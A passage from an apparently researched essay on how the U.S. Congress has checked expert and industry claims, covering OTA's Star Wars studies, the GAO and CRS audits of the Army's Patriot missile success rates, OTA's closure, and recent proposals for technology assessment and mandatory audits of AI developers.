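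OTA and the Defense Department spent months disagreeing about what the public could read. The SDI office helped OTA's staff revise the whole text into a version that both considered safe to publish. The Defense Department still refused to release the last three chapters, which dealt with ways the Soviet Union might fool or attack the missile defense. OTA printed the chapters' tables of contents and summarized their main conclusions in the first chapter. In the preface, it complained that the refusal would hide nothing that potential adversaries did not already know and would stifle "rational public debate."

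The missing pages dealt with SDI's weakest point, and the agency running the program had withheld them. The Pentagon may have had good reasons for some of its caution, but outsiders could not judge those reasons without seeing the chapters. Although members of Congress could use the classified version, independent scientists without clearances could read only OTA's conclusions and could not check the reasoning behind them. In 1984 Carter's critics had accused OTA of publishing too much, but four years later the secrecy rules protected both the program and OTA's analysis from outside criticism.

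### Slow, cautious and left-leaning?

The second study took about 20 months to reach Congress, and the public version took another nine. That was slow for a legislature that voted on the program's budget every year. But the Pentagon caused much of the nine-month delay, and the SDI office did not expect a decision on building the system until the early 1990s. Blair concedes that timeliness was a general problem for OTA, as it was at the National Academies, where he later worked.

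OTA was also cautious, as Bimber's theory would predict. It gave Congress five options, from accepting the SDI office's plan to returning to the more modest research of earlier years, and did not choose among them. But it was less cautious in its technical findings. It told Republicans that the President's favorite program might fail the first time it was used, which an office that cared only about keeping both parties happy would be unlikely to do.

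It is harder to tell whether OTA leaned left. Newt Gingrich, the Republican who became Speaker of the House in 1995, described its staff as mostly liberal Democrats. *'Catastrophic Failure'*, a reader's letter in the Los Angeles Times in 1988, dismissed the finding on software because OTA was "an arm of the Democratic Congress." Blair denies that the SDI reports were partisan, but he worked at OTA. Karas's book and the makeup of the panels are better evidence of a tilt, because they suggest that OTA's staff started out doubtful about SDI. However, people who knew the subject may have had sound technical reasons for doubt.

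The most useful evidence comes from institutions that had reasons to favor the program. The Livermore weapons laboratory was one of the main centers of SDI research, and one of its scientists had been among Carter's critics. *Space guns will not shield US from missiles, defense lab says*, by the Boston Globe reporter Fred Kaplan, describes a Livermore report that concluded that the space-based weapons planned for the 1990s would not be an effective shield. In April 1988 a panel of the Pentagon's own advisers recommended a much smaller first system that used only ground-based rockets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). By Goldman's reasoning, these opinions should count for more than another critic's, because Livermore and the Pentagon's advisers probably would not have shared OTA's doubts about the space weapons if those doubts were merely political.

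### Whether Congress listened

OTA changed the public argument. Lakoff and York admit that they "all but plundered" its three studies for their book. Votes that it changed are much harder to find. In May 1988, just after newspapers reported the findings, the House voted to keep its limits on SDI's budget and tests, according to Aviation Week (1988). But those limits already existed, and Congress had given the program less than requested since the beginning, so OTA's report gave members better reasons for what many of them were already doing.

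OTA probably had more influence on less famous subjects. Statecraft's interview with Blair describes how, during the debate over clean air legislation in the late 1980s, both parties' committee staff asked OTA's analysts to work out how particular provisions would affect individual states. Blair also credits an OTA study of the electricity industry with showing that more competition would not make the power system collapse, as some utilities had been telling Congress it would. In these cases members had not yet made up their minds, or at least needed someone to calculate a detail, whereas most had picked a side on SDI soon after Reagan's speech.

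Few members read the reports themselves. Blair remembers one-page versions that the staff called "Senator-sized summaries." He thinks OTA had few supporters among ordinary members because it depended on committee leaders. That hurt it in 1995, when the new Republican majority cut off its funding. He does not think the SDI reports were the main reason for the cut.

By 1993 the government had spent more than $30 billion on SDI, and the Secretary of Defense announced the "end of the Star Wars era," according to the Government Accountability Office's *Evolution and Current Issues*. That September, Abrahamson and another former director of the program published a defense of what the money had bought, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023). The system was supposed to stop a Soviet attack, but the Soviet Union had collapsed two years earlier. The government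 never deployed the space weapons, so nobody found out whether the software would have worked.

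## The Patriot missile: GAO and CRS check the Army's figures

Nobody ever used the Star Wars weapons in a war, but crews began using a smaller missile defense, the Patriot, in the Gulf War in January 1991. Iraq launched about 80 missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the crews fired 158 Patriots to stop them. Television audiences watched the explosions. On February 15, President Bush told workers at Raytheon, which made the Patriot, that the Patriot had intercepted 41 of 42 missiles, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992).

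The Patriot's use in the Gulf War could have been an outcome test like the longitude voyages, but nobody had arranged to measure the result. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) explains that most Patriot units ran without data recorders, apparently because of concern that recorders would cause malfunctions. Congress therefore had to judge the Patriot from a classified Army analysis. GAO and CRS went through the evidence behind that analysis, and the Army lowered its claims.

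### How GAO and CRS work

Unlike outside critics, GAO has a legal right to see government records. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, it can obtain whatever agency records it needs for an audit, evaluation or investigation. If an agency withholds a record, GAO can request it in writing, and the agency has 20 days to describe the record and explain the refusal. GAO can then report the refusal to the President and Congress, and sue.

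Agencies can still resist GAO's requests for records. GAO asked the Vice President's representatives for records of an energy task force, and complained in 2001 that they would discuss only whether it had the authority to ask (GAO 2001). In 2017 the U.S. Congress amended the law to confirm that GAO's right to records includes the right to sue for them.

GAO's auditors follow government auditing standards that require enough relevant, reliable evidence for each finding. GAO's *Agency Protocols* (2018) describes how auditors meet with the agency at the start and end of an audit and let it comment on a draft, so that it can correct mistakes before publication.

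CRS works more like a private research desk for members of Congress and their committees. In one year it handled about 62,000 requests for custom research, according to FAS's *Contrasting Views on Public Release of CRS Reports*. It keeps the questions and answers confidential, so a member can explore an unpopular idea, ask something basic, or ignore an unwelcome answer without opponents finding out.

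CRS analysts explain the evidence and the options but do not recommend a policy. The service also expects them to stay out of public controversy. FAS's *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service* recounts that in 2009 its director fired a division chief who had criticized the government's military commissions in a newspaper. In the Patriot inquiry, however, CRS prepared its report for a committee that was holding a public hearing, so anyone could see its findings.

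### How 100 percent became 25

The Patriot was originally an antiaircraft weapon. The Iraqi missile was a Soviet Scud lengthened to roughly double its range, and it usually broke up as it fell. A Patriot could therefore chase a fuel tank or other debris instead of the warhead.

A Patriot explodes near its target and sprays it with metal pellets. If it exploded where the computer predicted the target would be, the computer recorded a "probable kill." But the project's chief engineer told GAO that the system would still record a kill if the Patriot exploded at up to six times the distance at which it could do serious damage. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* concluded that Bush and General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded American forces in the war, probably didn't know that their claims of success were false.

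According to the committee, the official success rate fell from 100 percent to 96, 80, 70 and then 52 percent, and the Army had high confidence in only 25 percent. These figures did not all measure the same thing, as the table shows. An *engagement* means firing one or more Patriots at a Scud.

| When | Official figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| During the war | 33 of 33 (Schwarzkopf); 41 of 42 (Bush) | Scuds intercepted |
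| March 1991 | 45 of 47, or 96% | Scuds intercepted |
| May 1991 to early 1992 | 80% in Saudi Arabia, 50% in Israel, about 70% overall | Successful engagements, including warheads pushed off course |
| April 1992 | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel, 59% overall | Successful engagements after the Army redid its study |
| April 1992 | 52% | Warheads destroyed |
| April 1992 | 25% | Warheads destroyed, with high confidence |

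The Army reported a 70 percent success rate in both of its studies, but in the first it was the overall rate and in the second it was the rate for Saudi Arabia alone. A member of Congress who heard only "70 percent" could not have known which rate the speaker meant, or whether a warhead that missed the city but exploded in the desert counted as a success.

Nine officials from the Patriot project office and related Army offices made the assessment, with help from Raytheon. By April 1992 the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for analyzing the missile's performance, and between three and nine Raytheon employees had supported the work after the war. These people knew the Patriot well, but they had a lot to lose from a bad result. Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, pointed out that policymakers were citing the Patriot's success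 to justify spending more on the missile and on the Strategic Defense Initiative.

### Checking the records instead of the missile

Representative John Conyers, the Democratic chairman of the Government Operations Committee, wanted to know whether American soldiers could rely on the Patriot in another war. At a subcommittee hearing on April 7, 1992, CRS and GAO presented their reviews of the Army's first study. Neither tried to estimate how many Scuds the Patriots had destroyed.

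Steven Hildreth, the CRS analyst, asked only whether anyone should have high confidence in the Army's claims. In February the Army had taken congressional staff through its evidence for each engagement and said its data books contained everything it had used. Richard Davis of GAO traced the 70 percent claim back to the records behind it and described this work to the subcommittee in *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis 1992). Both men were checking whether the evidence supported the claims, and they could have found most of the problems without knowing how to build a missile.

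The Army told CRS that it had relied on battalion reports for about a quarter of the warheads it claimed to have destroyed, but its data books contained such reports for only one engagement. Only about a third of the claimed kills had evidence for every step that the Army's own method required, from the launch of the Scud to the damage on the ground.

The Army had based the 70 percent mainly on two documents. One was a spreadsheet that an Army training command had filled in by telephoning units in the Gulf and offices in the United States. GAO compared the spreadsheet's entries with the notes of the calls. In several cases, crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. In others, the spreadsheet listed a warhead as destroyed although the notes recorded that the Scud had gone off course. Some entries had no notes to support them.

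The manager responsible for the spreadsheet was not surprised. When GAO asked him, he said he had kept it to follow events during the war and had never intended it as an analysis of the Patriot, so he had not tried to clean up the data.

Hildreth also doubted that witnesses would remember such fast events accurately. He cited the USS *Vincennes*, a Navy cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. One operator had pressed the wrong button 23 times and later reported pressing the right one a few times. Radar tapes proved that officers were also wrong about whether the airliner was climbing or descending. No such tapes existed for most of the Patriot engagements.

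The other document was a draft survey of damage on the ground. One engineer had spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia, visiting sites days or weeks after the explosions, when people had often filled the craters and removed the debris. His survey covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements. GAO found that it swapped the dates of two events and misidentified a fuel tank in a photograph as a warhead.

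Worse, the survey counted a warhead as destroyed by a Patriot unless somebody found damage from it, even though some units had never looked for damage. If Patriots missed all of 30 warheads and investigators found damage from only ten, counting the other 20 as destroyed would give a success rate of 67 percent instead of zero.

Finding no damage can still be good evidence that a Patriot destroyed the warhead if the search was thorough. Suppose a destroyed warhead never leaves damage, and searchers would find the damage from a live one 90 percent of the time. Finding none then multiplies the odds that the Patriot succeeded by $1/0.1 = 10$. If searchers would find the damage only a third of the time, finding none multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

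The Army claimed more success in Saudi Arabia than in Israel, and differences in the search for damage could help explain why. Israeli teams searched quickly after each attack, mostly in and around Tel Aviv, where an explosion was hard to miss. The search in Saudi Arabia was much less complete, so more misses could have been counted as successes. The Army and Raytheon said that the Patriots had better angles of attack in Saudi Arabia, which could also explain a difference. The damage survey could not show which explanation was right.

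At the hearing, Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organization MITRE, defended the use of damage reports. He argued that a Scud warhead contained enough explosive to flatten most houses, so something must have stopped dozens of them from causing catastrophic damage. His argument is stronger for cities than for the desert. But even in a city, a warhead might have failed on its own, and Hildreth had heard from an eyewitness that some warheads contained only concrete.

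Hildreth was fair to the Army. He reported one engagement that the Army had scored as a failure but could have counted as a success, and he said that the Army's overall claims might still prove right. But he found credible evidence at every step for only one claimed kill. TIME's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* quoted his testimony that the Army's 1991 data would support only "one warhead kill."

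The check was hard to rebut because it was narrow. The Army could answer Hildreth's complaint only by producing better records. If he had claimed instead that the Patriots missed nearly every Scud, Raytheon's engineers could have argued with him about fuses and radar.

### Postol's videotapes

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had advised the head of the Navy on weapons, told the same hearing that the success rate could be well below 10 percent and possibly zero. His analysis, *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (Postol 1992), used television footage of about 30 percent of the engagements.

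Postol compared the Patriot to a shotgun, whose pellets spread out as they travel, so a target 30 meters away is one-ninth as likely to be damaged as one 10 meters away. He had about 25 clear observations of Patriots missing, usually by hundreds of meters.

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at a Washington research center, disagreed, using charts and tapes that Raytheon had prepared. He pointed out that a television camera takes 30 pictures a second, and a Scud moves about 35 meters between pictures. To destroy a Scud, a Patriot has to explode just in front of it. By the time the camera takes its next picture, the Scud may have passed the explosion, so a hit can look like a miss.

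Zimmerman was right about the camera, but the delay between pictures can explain only small misses. An American Physical Society panel that included Sullivan later estimated the movement between pictures at about 70 meters at the altitude of many first interception attempts, and about 33 meters at lower altitudes. Postol's median miss was 600 meters, more than eight times the larger figure. The flatness of the picture can't explain that distance either, because it can make the gap between two objects look smaller than it is, but not larger.

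A member of Congress could have followed that much with a calculator. It was harder to tell whether the bright falling dots were warheads or scrap, and whether the flashes on the ground were warheads exploding. Sullivan and colleagues thought the dots were warheads because they fell from about 11 kilometers in roughly 10 seconds, while an empty fuel tank would take 25 to 50. They thought the flashes were consistent with the explosive in Scuds. A panel member from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had reservations about identifying the dots as warheads but supported the overall conclusion.

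In *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999), Zimmerman and two Raytheon engineers, Stein and Kantelis, argued that a heavy object hitting the ground at high speed can make a bright flash without any explosive. They also reported that searchers had recovered Scud debris with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it after two engagements that counted as failures under Postol's method. That would be strong evidence against Postol if the debris came from the missiles in those engagements, but a legislator would have needed the records from the recovery sites to check.

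Postol also tried to show with probability that the Army's rate for Saudi Arabia was implausible. If three Patriots together destroy a Scud 80 percent of the time, and they succeed or fail independently, each has a chance of

$$1 - (1 - 0.8)^{1/3} \approx 0.42$$

He calculated odds of more than 60,000 to 1 against a random sample showing 25 misses and one hit. But even a perfect defense might fire three Patriots at each Scud and hit it with only one, so two of every three Patriots would miss.

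Postol and his colleague George Lewis later counted whole engagements, which is a better method. They scored at least 26 as failures and found no destroyed warheads. The Army's second study put failures at no more than 18 in about 44 engagements. The two counts could not both be right, even if every Patriot that nobody filmed had succeeded.

Representative Frank Horton, the committee's senior Republican, asked GAO to review the video evidence. In *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), a letter sent that October, GAO concluded that the tapes were not a reliable way to determine how many Scuds the Patriots had hit or missed. GAO had interviewed experts from universities, the Army, the missile's makers and Zimmerman's research center, but had not done its own technical review of the tapes.

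This work was much weaker than GAO's April audit, which had compared the Army's claims with readable records. Here GAO mostly passed on the opinions of experts, some of whom had a stake in the Patriot. It listed CRS analysts among those who distrusted the tapes, but Sullivan and colleagues reported that CRS had never taken a position on Postol and Lewis's method. The analysts may have been speaking only for themselves.

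GAO also asked whether the tapes could *conclusively* prove that Patriots hit no Scuds. The tapes could fail to prove that and still show that most Patriots missed. GAO needed its own specialists in missiles and optics, or a mixed panel like the one that had reviewed the reactor study for Udall, to judge how much the tapes showed. Sullivan's panel examined the method closely, but its article appeared seven years after the hearing.

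### What 9 percent means

The Army redid its study during the committee's investigation, and GAO reviewed the new version in *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992). GAO reported strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 percent of engagements, or four Scuds. The evidence included Patriot fragments or holes in a recovered Scud, and radar records of a Scud slowing sharply amid debris. In another 16 percent, or about seven Scuds, computer data showed that a Patriot had come close, and nobody had reported damage.

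Together these made up the 25 percent in which the Army had "high confidence." The deputy project manager told GAO that the label meant the scorers had more confidence in those cases than in the others, not that the Army was certain.

GAO's 9 percent was the share of cases with strong evidence that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead, not the Patriot's success rate. GAO would have reported the same figure whether Patriots had destroyed 20 warheads or only four, as long as four cases had strong evidence. Hildreth's count of one kill doesn't contradict GAO's four, because they examined different Army studies and used different tests.

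The House Committee on Government Operations went further, saying there was a strong case that Patriots had hit only 9 percent of the warheads, though it admitted the true figure might be higher. It also seriously doubted the few hits with the best evidence. Israeli officials, who had studied the attacks on their country, credited the Patriot with destroying at most one or two warheads there.

General Jay Garner, who testified for the Army, called the Patriot's record "a miracle performance." He said the Army knew the missile had succeeded but had no scientific proof, and that it had collected the best data it could in a war. The crews could reasonably be excused, since they had more urgent things to do than keep records. But that did not justify telling Congress, without proof, that the success rate was 80 percent.

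Raytheon's Robert Stein argued that the missile should also get credit for helping to keep Israel out of the war and the coalition together. Postol agreed that the Patriot had been a political and psychological success, and said that before the war he might have considered a 10 percent success rate pretty good. This success was a fair defense of sending Patriots to Israel, but Congress could not use it to estimate how many warheads the missile would stop in the next war.

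### What changed afterward

The Army stopped using the spreadsheet, collected more records from its units and sent a team to Israel to find out why the Israelis' figures were so much lower. GAO and CRS deserve only part of the credit for these changes, because the project office told GAO that it had already noticed weaknesses in its first study and had held off submitting it to Army headquarters.

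In 1999 the Pentagon's overall rate was still 59 percent, and the Army's scores for individual Scuds were still secret. The American Physical Society had offered in 1994 to compare those scores with the videotapes, but the Pentagon replied that another review would add little. Without the scores, outsiders could not find out which engagements the two sides disagreed about.

The Army kept improving the missile, which Postol also wanted. GAO's *Patriot PAC-3* describes a later version, the PAC-3, that was designed to collide with its target instead of exploding nearby. The new design addressed one of the old missile's weaknesses, but that does not show that the audit caused the change.

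Sullivan's panel concluded that the project office and manufacturer should not be the only ones to study a new weapon's performance after a war, because they have too much at stake. In their 1999 reply, Stein and colleagues defended the Patriot on almost every technical point but agreed almost completely with the panel's broad lessons.

In 2003, after another war with Iraq, the Army again claimed a perfect record for the Patriot. *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003) quotes Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, calling this "at best, a wild twisting of the facts." She had consulted the Army's own report, which listed 23 Iraqi launches and nine intercepts.

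## After the Office of Technology Assessment closed

GAO and CRS, which embarrassed the Army over the Patriot missile in 1992, still work for Congress. OTA closed in 1995 because Congress stopped funding it. Poor work was not the official reason, and even the two subcommittee chairmen who led the effort to close OTA spoke well of its work.

### How OTA lost its money

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut federal spending. FYI's *On the Edge* (1995), a news report on science policy, says that congressional leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion legislative budget. OTA had 190 employees and cost about $22 million a year, less than 1 percent of that budget.

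The House nearly saved OTA. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, proposed moving a smaller version into the Congressional Research Service for $15 million. In June 1995 the House rejected the funding 213–214, and Democrats protested that the Republican leadership had ignored two Democrats who were trying to vote. FYI's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) describes the uproar that followed. The leaders agreed to set the result aside, and the House then approved the funding 220–204.

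The Senate rejected a similar attempt to save OTA in July by 54–45, according to FYI's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). One of the sponsors was Orrin Hatch, the Republican who in 1984 had asked for an ethics investigation over OTA's first Star Wars paper. House and Senate negotiators then decided that OTA was "a luxury" and dropped its funding, COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported.

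### The case for closing it, and the replies

Cost was the simplest argument for closing OTA and probably the weakest. Representative Vic Fazio pointed out that the House bill was already $26 million below its spending limit, which was more than OTA's whole budget. Henry Hyde, a conservative Republican, thought that objective advice on technology could save the government "millions and billions." Advice could do that only if it changed what Congress bought, and it is hard to find a vote on Star Wars that OTA changed.

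Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee, said that OTA duplicated the work of the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and GAO. This complaint was older than the Republican majority. CRS quotes Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, raising it in 1979, along with a charge that most OTA studies gathered dust in a warehouse. Senator Daniel Inouye replied in 1995 that GAO employed auditors, not scientists, that CRS was busy answering members' questions, and that both were likely to have their budgets cut. He was right about GAO, to which Congress was handing OTA's work. GAO's staff fell by 39 percent between 1992 and 1998, according to Statecraft.

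Packard's Senate counterpart, Connie Mack, complained that OTA had strayed into subjects that were not strictly technological, according to FYI's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995). But the 1972 Act required OTA to study technology's economic, social and political effects as well as its physical ones.

The complaint about slowness was fair. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports too often arrived after Congress had decided. OTA had faster ways to help, and its staff testified to committees 38 times in 1994, but its main product was still a long report.

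Some Republicans also thought OTA was biased. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on Star Wars "pernicious and distorted." But Mack said at his hearing that he was not finding fault with OTA's work. Members may have avoided complaining about bias in public because cost was easier to defend as a reason for closing the office, so the record of the debate cannot show how much the belief that OTA was biased mattered.

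Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, warned in a speech that without OTA, Congress would have to rely on "organizations with a stake in keeping alive programs that benefit their interests" (quoted in Center for Study of Responsive Law, 2026).

### Why its supporters lost

Bimber (1998) argues in *The Death of an Agency* that Congress chose to close OTA because it was tiny and obscure and had no constituency to defend it. Legislators wanted to look thrifty, but powerful interests protected most of the larger agencies. The budget figures fit this explanation. Senate leaders also planned to cut GAO's $449 million budget by a quarter, which would save about $112 million, five times as much as closing OTA. But only closing OTA would let members say they had eliminated an entire agency.

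Blair (2013), in *Closing OTA*, mostly agrees, and adds that no regular step in the work of Congress depended on OTA. Committees need cost estimates from the Congressional Budget Office for most of the bills they approve, but no work stopped when an OTA report was missing.

John Gibbons, who directed OTA during the Star Wars dispute, warned in 2005 that a revived OTA would not be safe if its studies repeatedly proved inconvenient to "vested political interests." Blair told Statecraft that he doubted inconvenient studies were why OTA closed in 1995, but thought Gibbons's warning could well be true now.

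The two explanations fit together. Any honest checker will eventually disappoint powerful people, and it has to survive their opposition. OTA's neutrality had limited the number of its enemies, but it gave most members no reason to fight for the office. The House vote shows that OTA had plenty of mild support, but it lacked members who would hold up a spending bill to save it. OTA worked only for committees, while CRS answers questions from any member, so nearly every member's office would lose something if CRS closed. According to Blair, about a third of the members were new in 1995, and many of them did not know what OTA was.

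Newt Gingrich, one of the people most responsible for the closure, later seemed to regret it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Curious Letter from Newt Gingrich on OTA* (2019) reproduces part of a 2006 letter in which he told Houghton that he agreed about "the essential nature of the OTA" and wanted to find new ways to re-establish it. He may only have been polite to an old colleague.

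### Who did the work afterward

Gingrich had argued that members could talk to scientists directly, and asked a reporter in 2004 why anyone would put a filter between them. Blair told a congressman who made the same argument that he needed a house inspector. A member who hears two Nobel laureates disagree has plenty of expert advice but still can't tell which of them to believe.

Congress at first used the National Academies more, but its use soon fell back to the earlier level. The Academies usually try to get their experts to agree on a recommendation. Jon Peha, an engineering professor whom CRS quotes, points out that many members would rather see the options and choose for themselves.

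The Congressional Research Service (CRS) lays out options, but its analysts mostly work in hours, days or weeks, using published work. This approach is poorly suited to technologies so new that little has been published about them.

GAO came closest to replacing OTA. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. Three senators wanted to know about border control technology, and GAO settled on biometrics, such as fingerprint and face recognition. It followed its regular audit process and got advice from 35 outside experts at two meetings that the National Academies convened at its request. The report came out in November 2002.

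The table compares this arrangement with OTA's.

| | OTA | GAO's technology assessments, 2002 to early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Its own law | Instructions in spending committees' reports |
| Oversight | A board of 12 members of Congress, half from each party | GAO's head, the Comptroller General |
| Who could start a study | A committee chairman, the board, or the director in consultation with the board | From 2004, a Senate committee wanted only studies that the leaders of both chambers supported |
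| Outside experts | A panel for each full study, with opposing interests represented | Experts whom the National Academies helped to convene |
| Output | About 750 publications in 23 years | 16 assessments in 18 years |

The last row overstates the difference, because OTA's total includes short papers and workshop proceedings, and GAO also published other technical reports. But even by a generous count, GAO did far fewer assessments.

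GAO's methods also suited auditing better than technology assessment. Auditors compare claims with records, as GAO did with the Army's figures for the Patriot. There may be no such record for a technology assessment, which is largely about the future. GAO had already struggled with Postol's videotapes, which required it to do its own technical analysis.

In January 2019 GAO created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which could help with this weakness. GAO planned to expand the team from 49 people to as many as 140. GAO says the team also develops policy options and gives committees technical help on request. Blair told Statecraft that the GAO version still lacked the peer review, expert staff and outside advisers that had made OTA's studies strong. He is defending his old employer, but *Technology assessment*, from R Street, a think tank that has favored reviving OTA,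 also finds that the two offices differ in culture, method and oversight.

The case for building on GAO is mostly practical. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress* argues that GAO's technology team has already secured funding, the biggest hurdle. GAO is also large and useful enough to withstand a chairman's anger. No law requires GAO to keep the technology team at any particular size, so the team has less protection than GAO as a whole.

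### The 2019 review

Congress asked for an outside opinion on whether it once again needed a separate office for technology assessment. It told the Congressional Research Service (CRS) to hire the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments on management. The choice of CRS was awkward because one of the questions was whether a new office would duplicate CRS's work.

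The National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019) put much of the blame on Congress. Committee staff had fallen by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, and hearings by 63 percent over a similar period. With fewer people to read reports and fewer occasions to use them, more advice would not necessarily help. A Harvard study that year reached much the same conclusion, calling Congress one of the most advised bodies in the world.

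The panel recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and creating a small office under a congressional science adviser, who would help committees recruit their own experts. Thomas (2019) reported that the panel did not recommend reviving OTA. Michael McCord, a panel member, said he doubted that support for the office would last, because Congress had chosen not to revive it for nearly 25 years. That was a sensible political forecast, but it left open whether a new OTA would give better advice than GAO.

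### The bill of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill, H.R. 10946, to replace OTA with a Congressional Office of Technology. Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) lists artificial intelligence, fusion energy and biotechnology among the sponsors' reasons. According to Will's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (2026), the office would have to answer questions within two weeks, and its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry for up to a year.

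The two-week limit is a response to the complaint that OTA was too slow. Two weeks is long enough for a support check on a company's claim, but much too short for a panel of opposing experts or a counter-study. The limit also revives the problem of duplication, because the 2019 review listed CRS as the current provider of answers that take between an hour and three weeks. The office would still need to write longer reports to add much.

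Borrowing staff from industry is harder to judge. AI companies employ many of the people who understand the newest systems, so an office that refused to hire any of them would know less. But an engineer who expects to return to an AI company in a few months has a stake in the office's conclusions, even if that engineer is honest. The office could keep such people away from questions about their employers and have someone without industry ties check their work. A one-year limit on their stay also means that many of them would leave before they could finish a study as long as those OTA wrote.

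The bill specifies no funding. Supporters most recently asked for $6 million. In 2019 prices, OTA's last full budget was $33.4 million, or about $176,000 for each of its 190 employees. At that rate, $6 million would pay for about 34 people, and inflation since 2019 would reduce that number.

By early December there was no news of a hearing or a vote. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in early January. Similar bills have failed in earlier Congresses.

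In the meantime, GAO is expanding its plans. Under its strategy for 2027 to 2032, it will continue technology assessments, examine how well AI rules work and make it easier to hire AI specialists (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*). It may struggle to carry this out because it has lost many people from its information technology unit.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) supports a new office but argues that OTA failed because too few members ever used it. It cites research on science advice which holds that advice must be credible, legitimate and relevant to a decision at hand, and that improving one of these usually harms the others. OTA's long reviews, for example, made its reports more trustworthy but also late. If the federation is right, quick answers for ordinary members could do more for a new office's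 survival than for the quality of its advice, because they would give hundreds of members' offices a reason to defend it.

### AI companies offer Congress draft laws

The debate over AI law shows the need for independent advice. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) says that lobbyists for the largest AI companies are taking draft bills around Congress. One draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The federation is also trying to influence the outcome, and offers legislators dozens of its own policy proposals.

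A legislator who does not know how an AI model works can still see that the draft, like Kehoe's rule for leaded gasoline, keeps the product on sale until someone else proves that it is dangerous. Much of the evidence about a new model would come from its developer's tests, so the government would have to prove its case largely with the company's data.

### Audits required by law

A legislature can also make a company produce evidence that an outsider can check. Illinois did this with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and requires large AI developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

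An auditor with access to a company's records can check its public claims as GAO checked the Army's. Legislators don't have to understand the technology to see that a company has no record of a test it said it had run. The audits also continue if legislators lose interest, unless someone repeals the law or stops enforcing it.

The auditor still has to survive the people it disappoints, and here those people are the companies. Businesses usually choose and pay the accountants who audit their books. If AI developers do the same, they can reward lenient auditors without bribing anyone. Suppose half of all auditors are strict and fail half of the companies they examine, while the rest pass everyone. A company that passes keeps its auditor, and a company that fails picks a new one at random. Strict auditors then lose half of their clients each year and regain half of those, so their share of the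 market falls by a quarter annually. After five years it is

$$50\% \times 0.75^5 \approx 12\%$$

Nobody in this example has lied. The pressure could be worse with only a few large developers to audit, because losing one client might cost an auditor much of its income.

One remedy is for the state to assign the auditors and pay them with a fee collected from the companies, so that a company could not dismiss an auditor for an unfavorable report. But the state agency might choose badly or be too close to the industry. Officials could limit that risk by drawing auditors at random from a list of qualified firms, though few firms may both understand the systems and have no other business with the developers. A fixed term of several years would also help, because an auditor needs time to learn how a company works.

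Legislators would also have to decide what the companies must record. GAO could not work out the Patriot's true success rate because most units ran without data recorders. An AI company that keeps poor records of its safety tests would leave its auditor in the same position.

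## Which checks exposed biased advice, and what theory predicts

The table compares the eight cases. The reactor estimates take up two rows because the US Congress and the West German Bundestag checked them in different ways.

| Case | Who held the data | What the checkers tested | What they exposed | How long it took | Did the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude prize, 1714–73 | Harrison had the watch, but astronomers measured its error | A result at sea, and later whether others could copy the watch | Nothing wrong with the watch | 47 years until the watch sailed, 12 more until the last payment | Parliament paid, in the end by a special grant |
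| Leaded gasoline hearings, 1966 | Mostly a laboratory paid by the lead industry | One expert's claims, by questioning him and hearing a critic | Overconfidence, and no comparison with natural lead levels | About a week | Not directly; a federal rule came in 1973 |
| Safeguard hearings and audit, 1969–71 | The Pentagon, which kept some of it secret | Rival estimates, then the witnesses' calculations | Different assumptions, and errors on both sides | Months for the hearings; the audit came two years after the vote | Not in 1969; a leading supporter turned against part of the system in 1970 |
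| Science court, from 1967 | Each side's experts | The wording of disputed claims, in a trial by mail | Vague claims and a misunderstanding | No government held the full procedure | There was none to change |
| Reactor estimates, United States, 1975–79 | The regulator's study team | The study's methods and margins of error | Greatly understated uncertainty | Three years from study to review | The regulator withdrew its endorsement, but Congress had already voted |
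| Reactor estimates, West Germany, 1981–82 | The established safety institute | The same risks, in a second study by critics | Which assumptions caused the gap | More than a year | No, the Bundestag let the plant go ahead |
| OTA on Star Wars, 1984–88 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Whether the system could work, including its software | Reliance on unproven technology, and a serious risk of software failure | 20 months for the second full study, 9 more for the public version | It is hard to find a vote that did |
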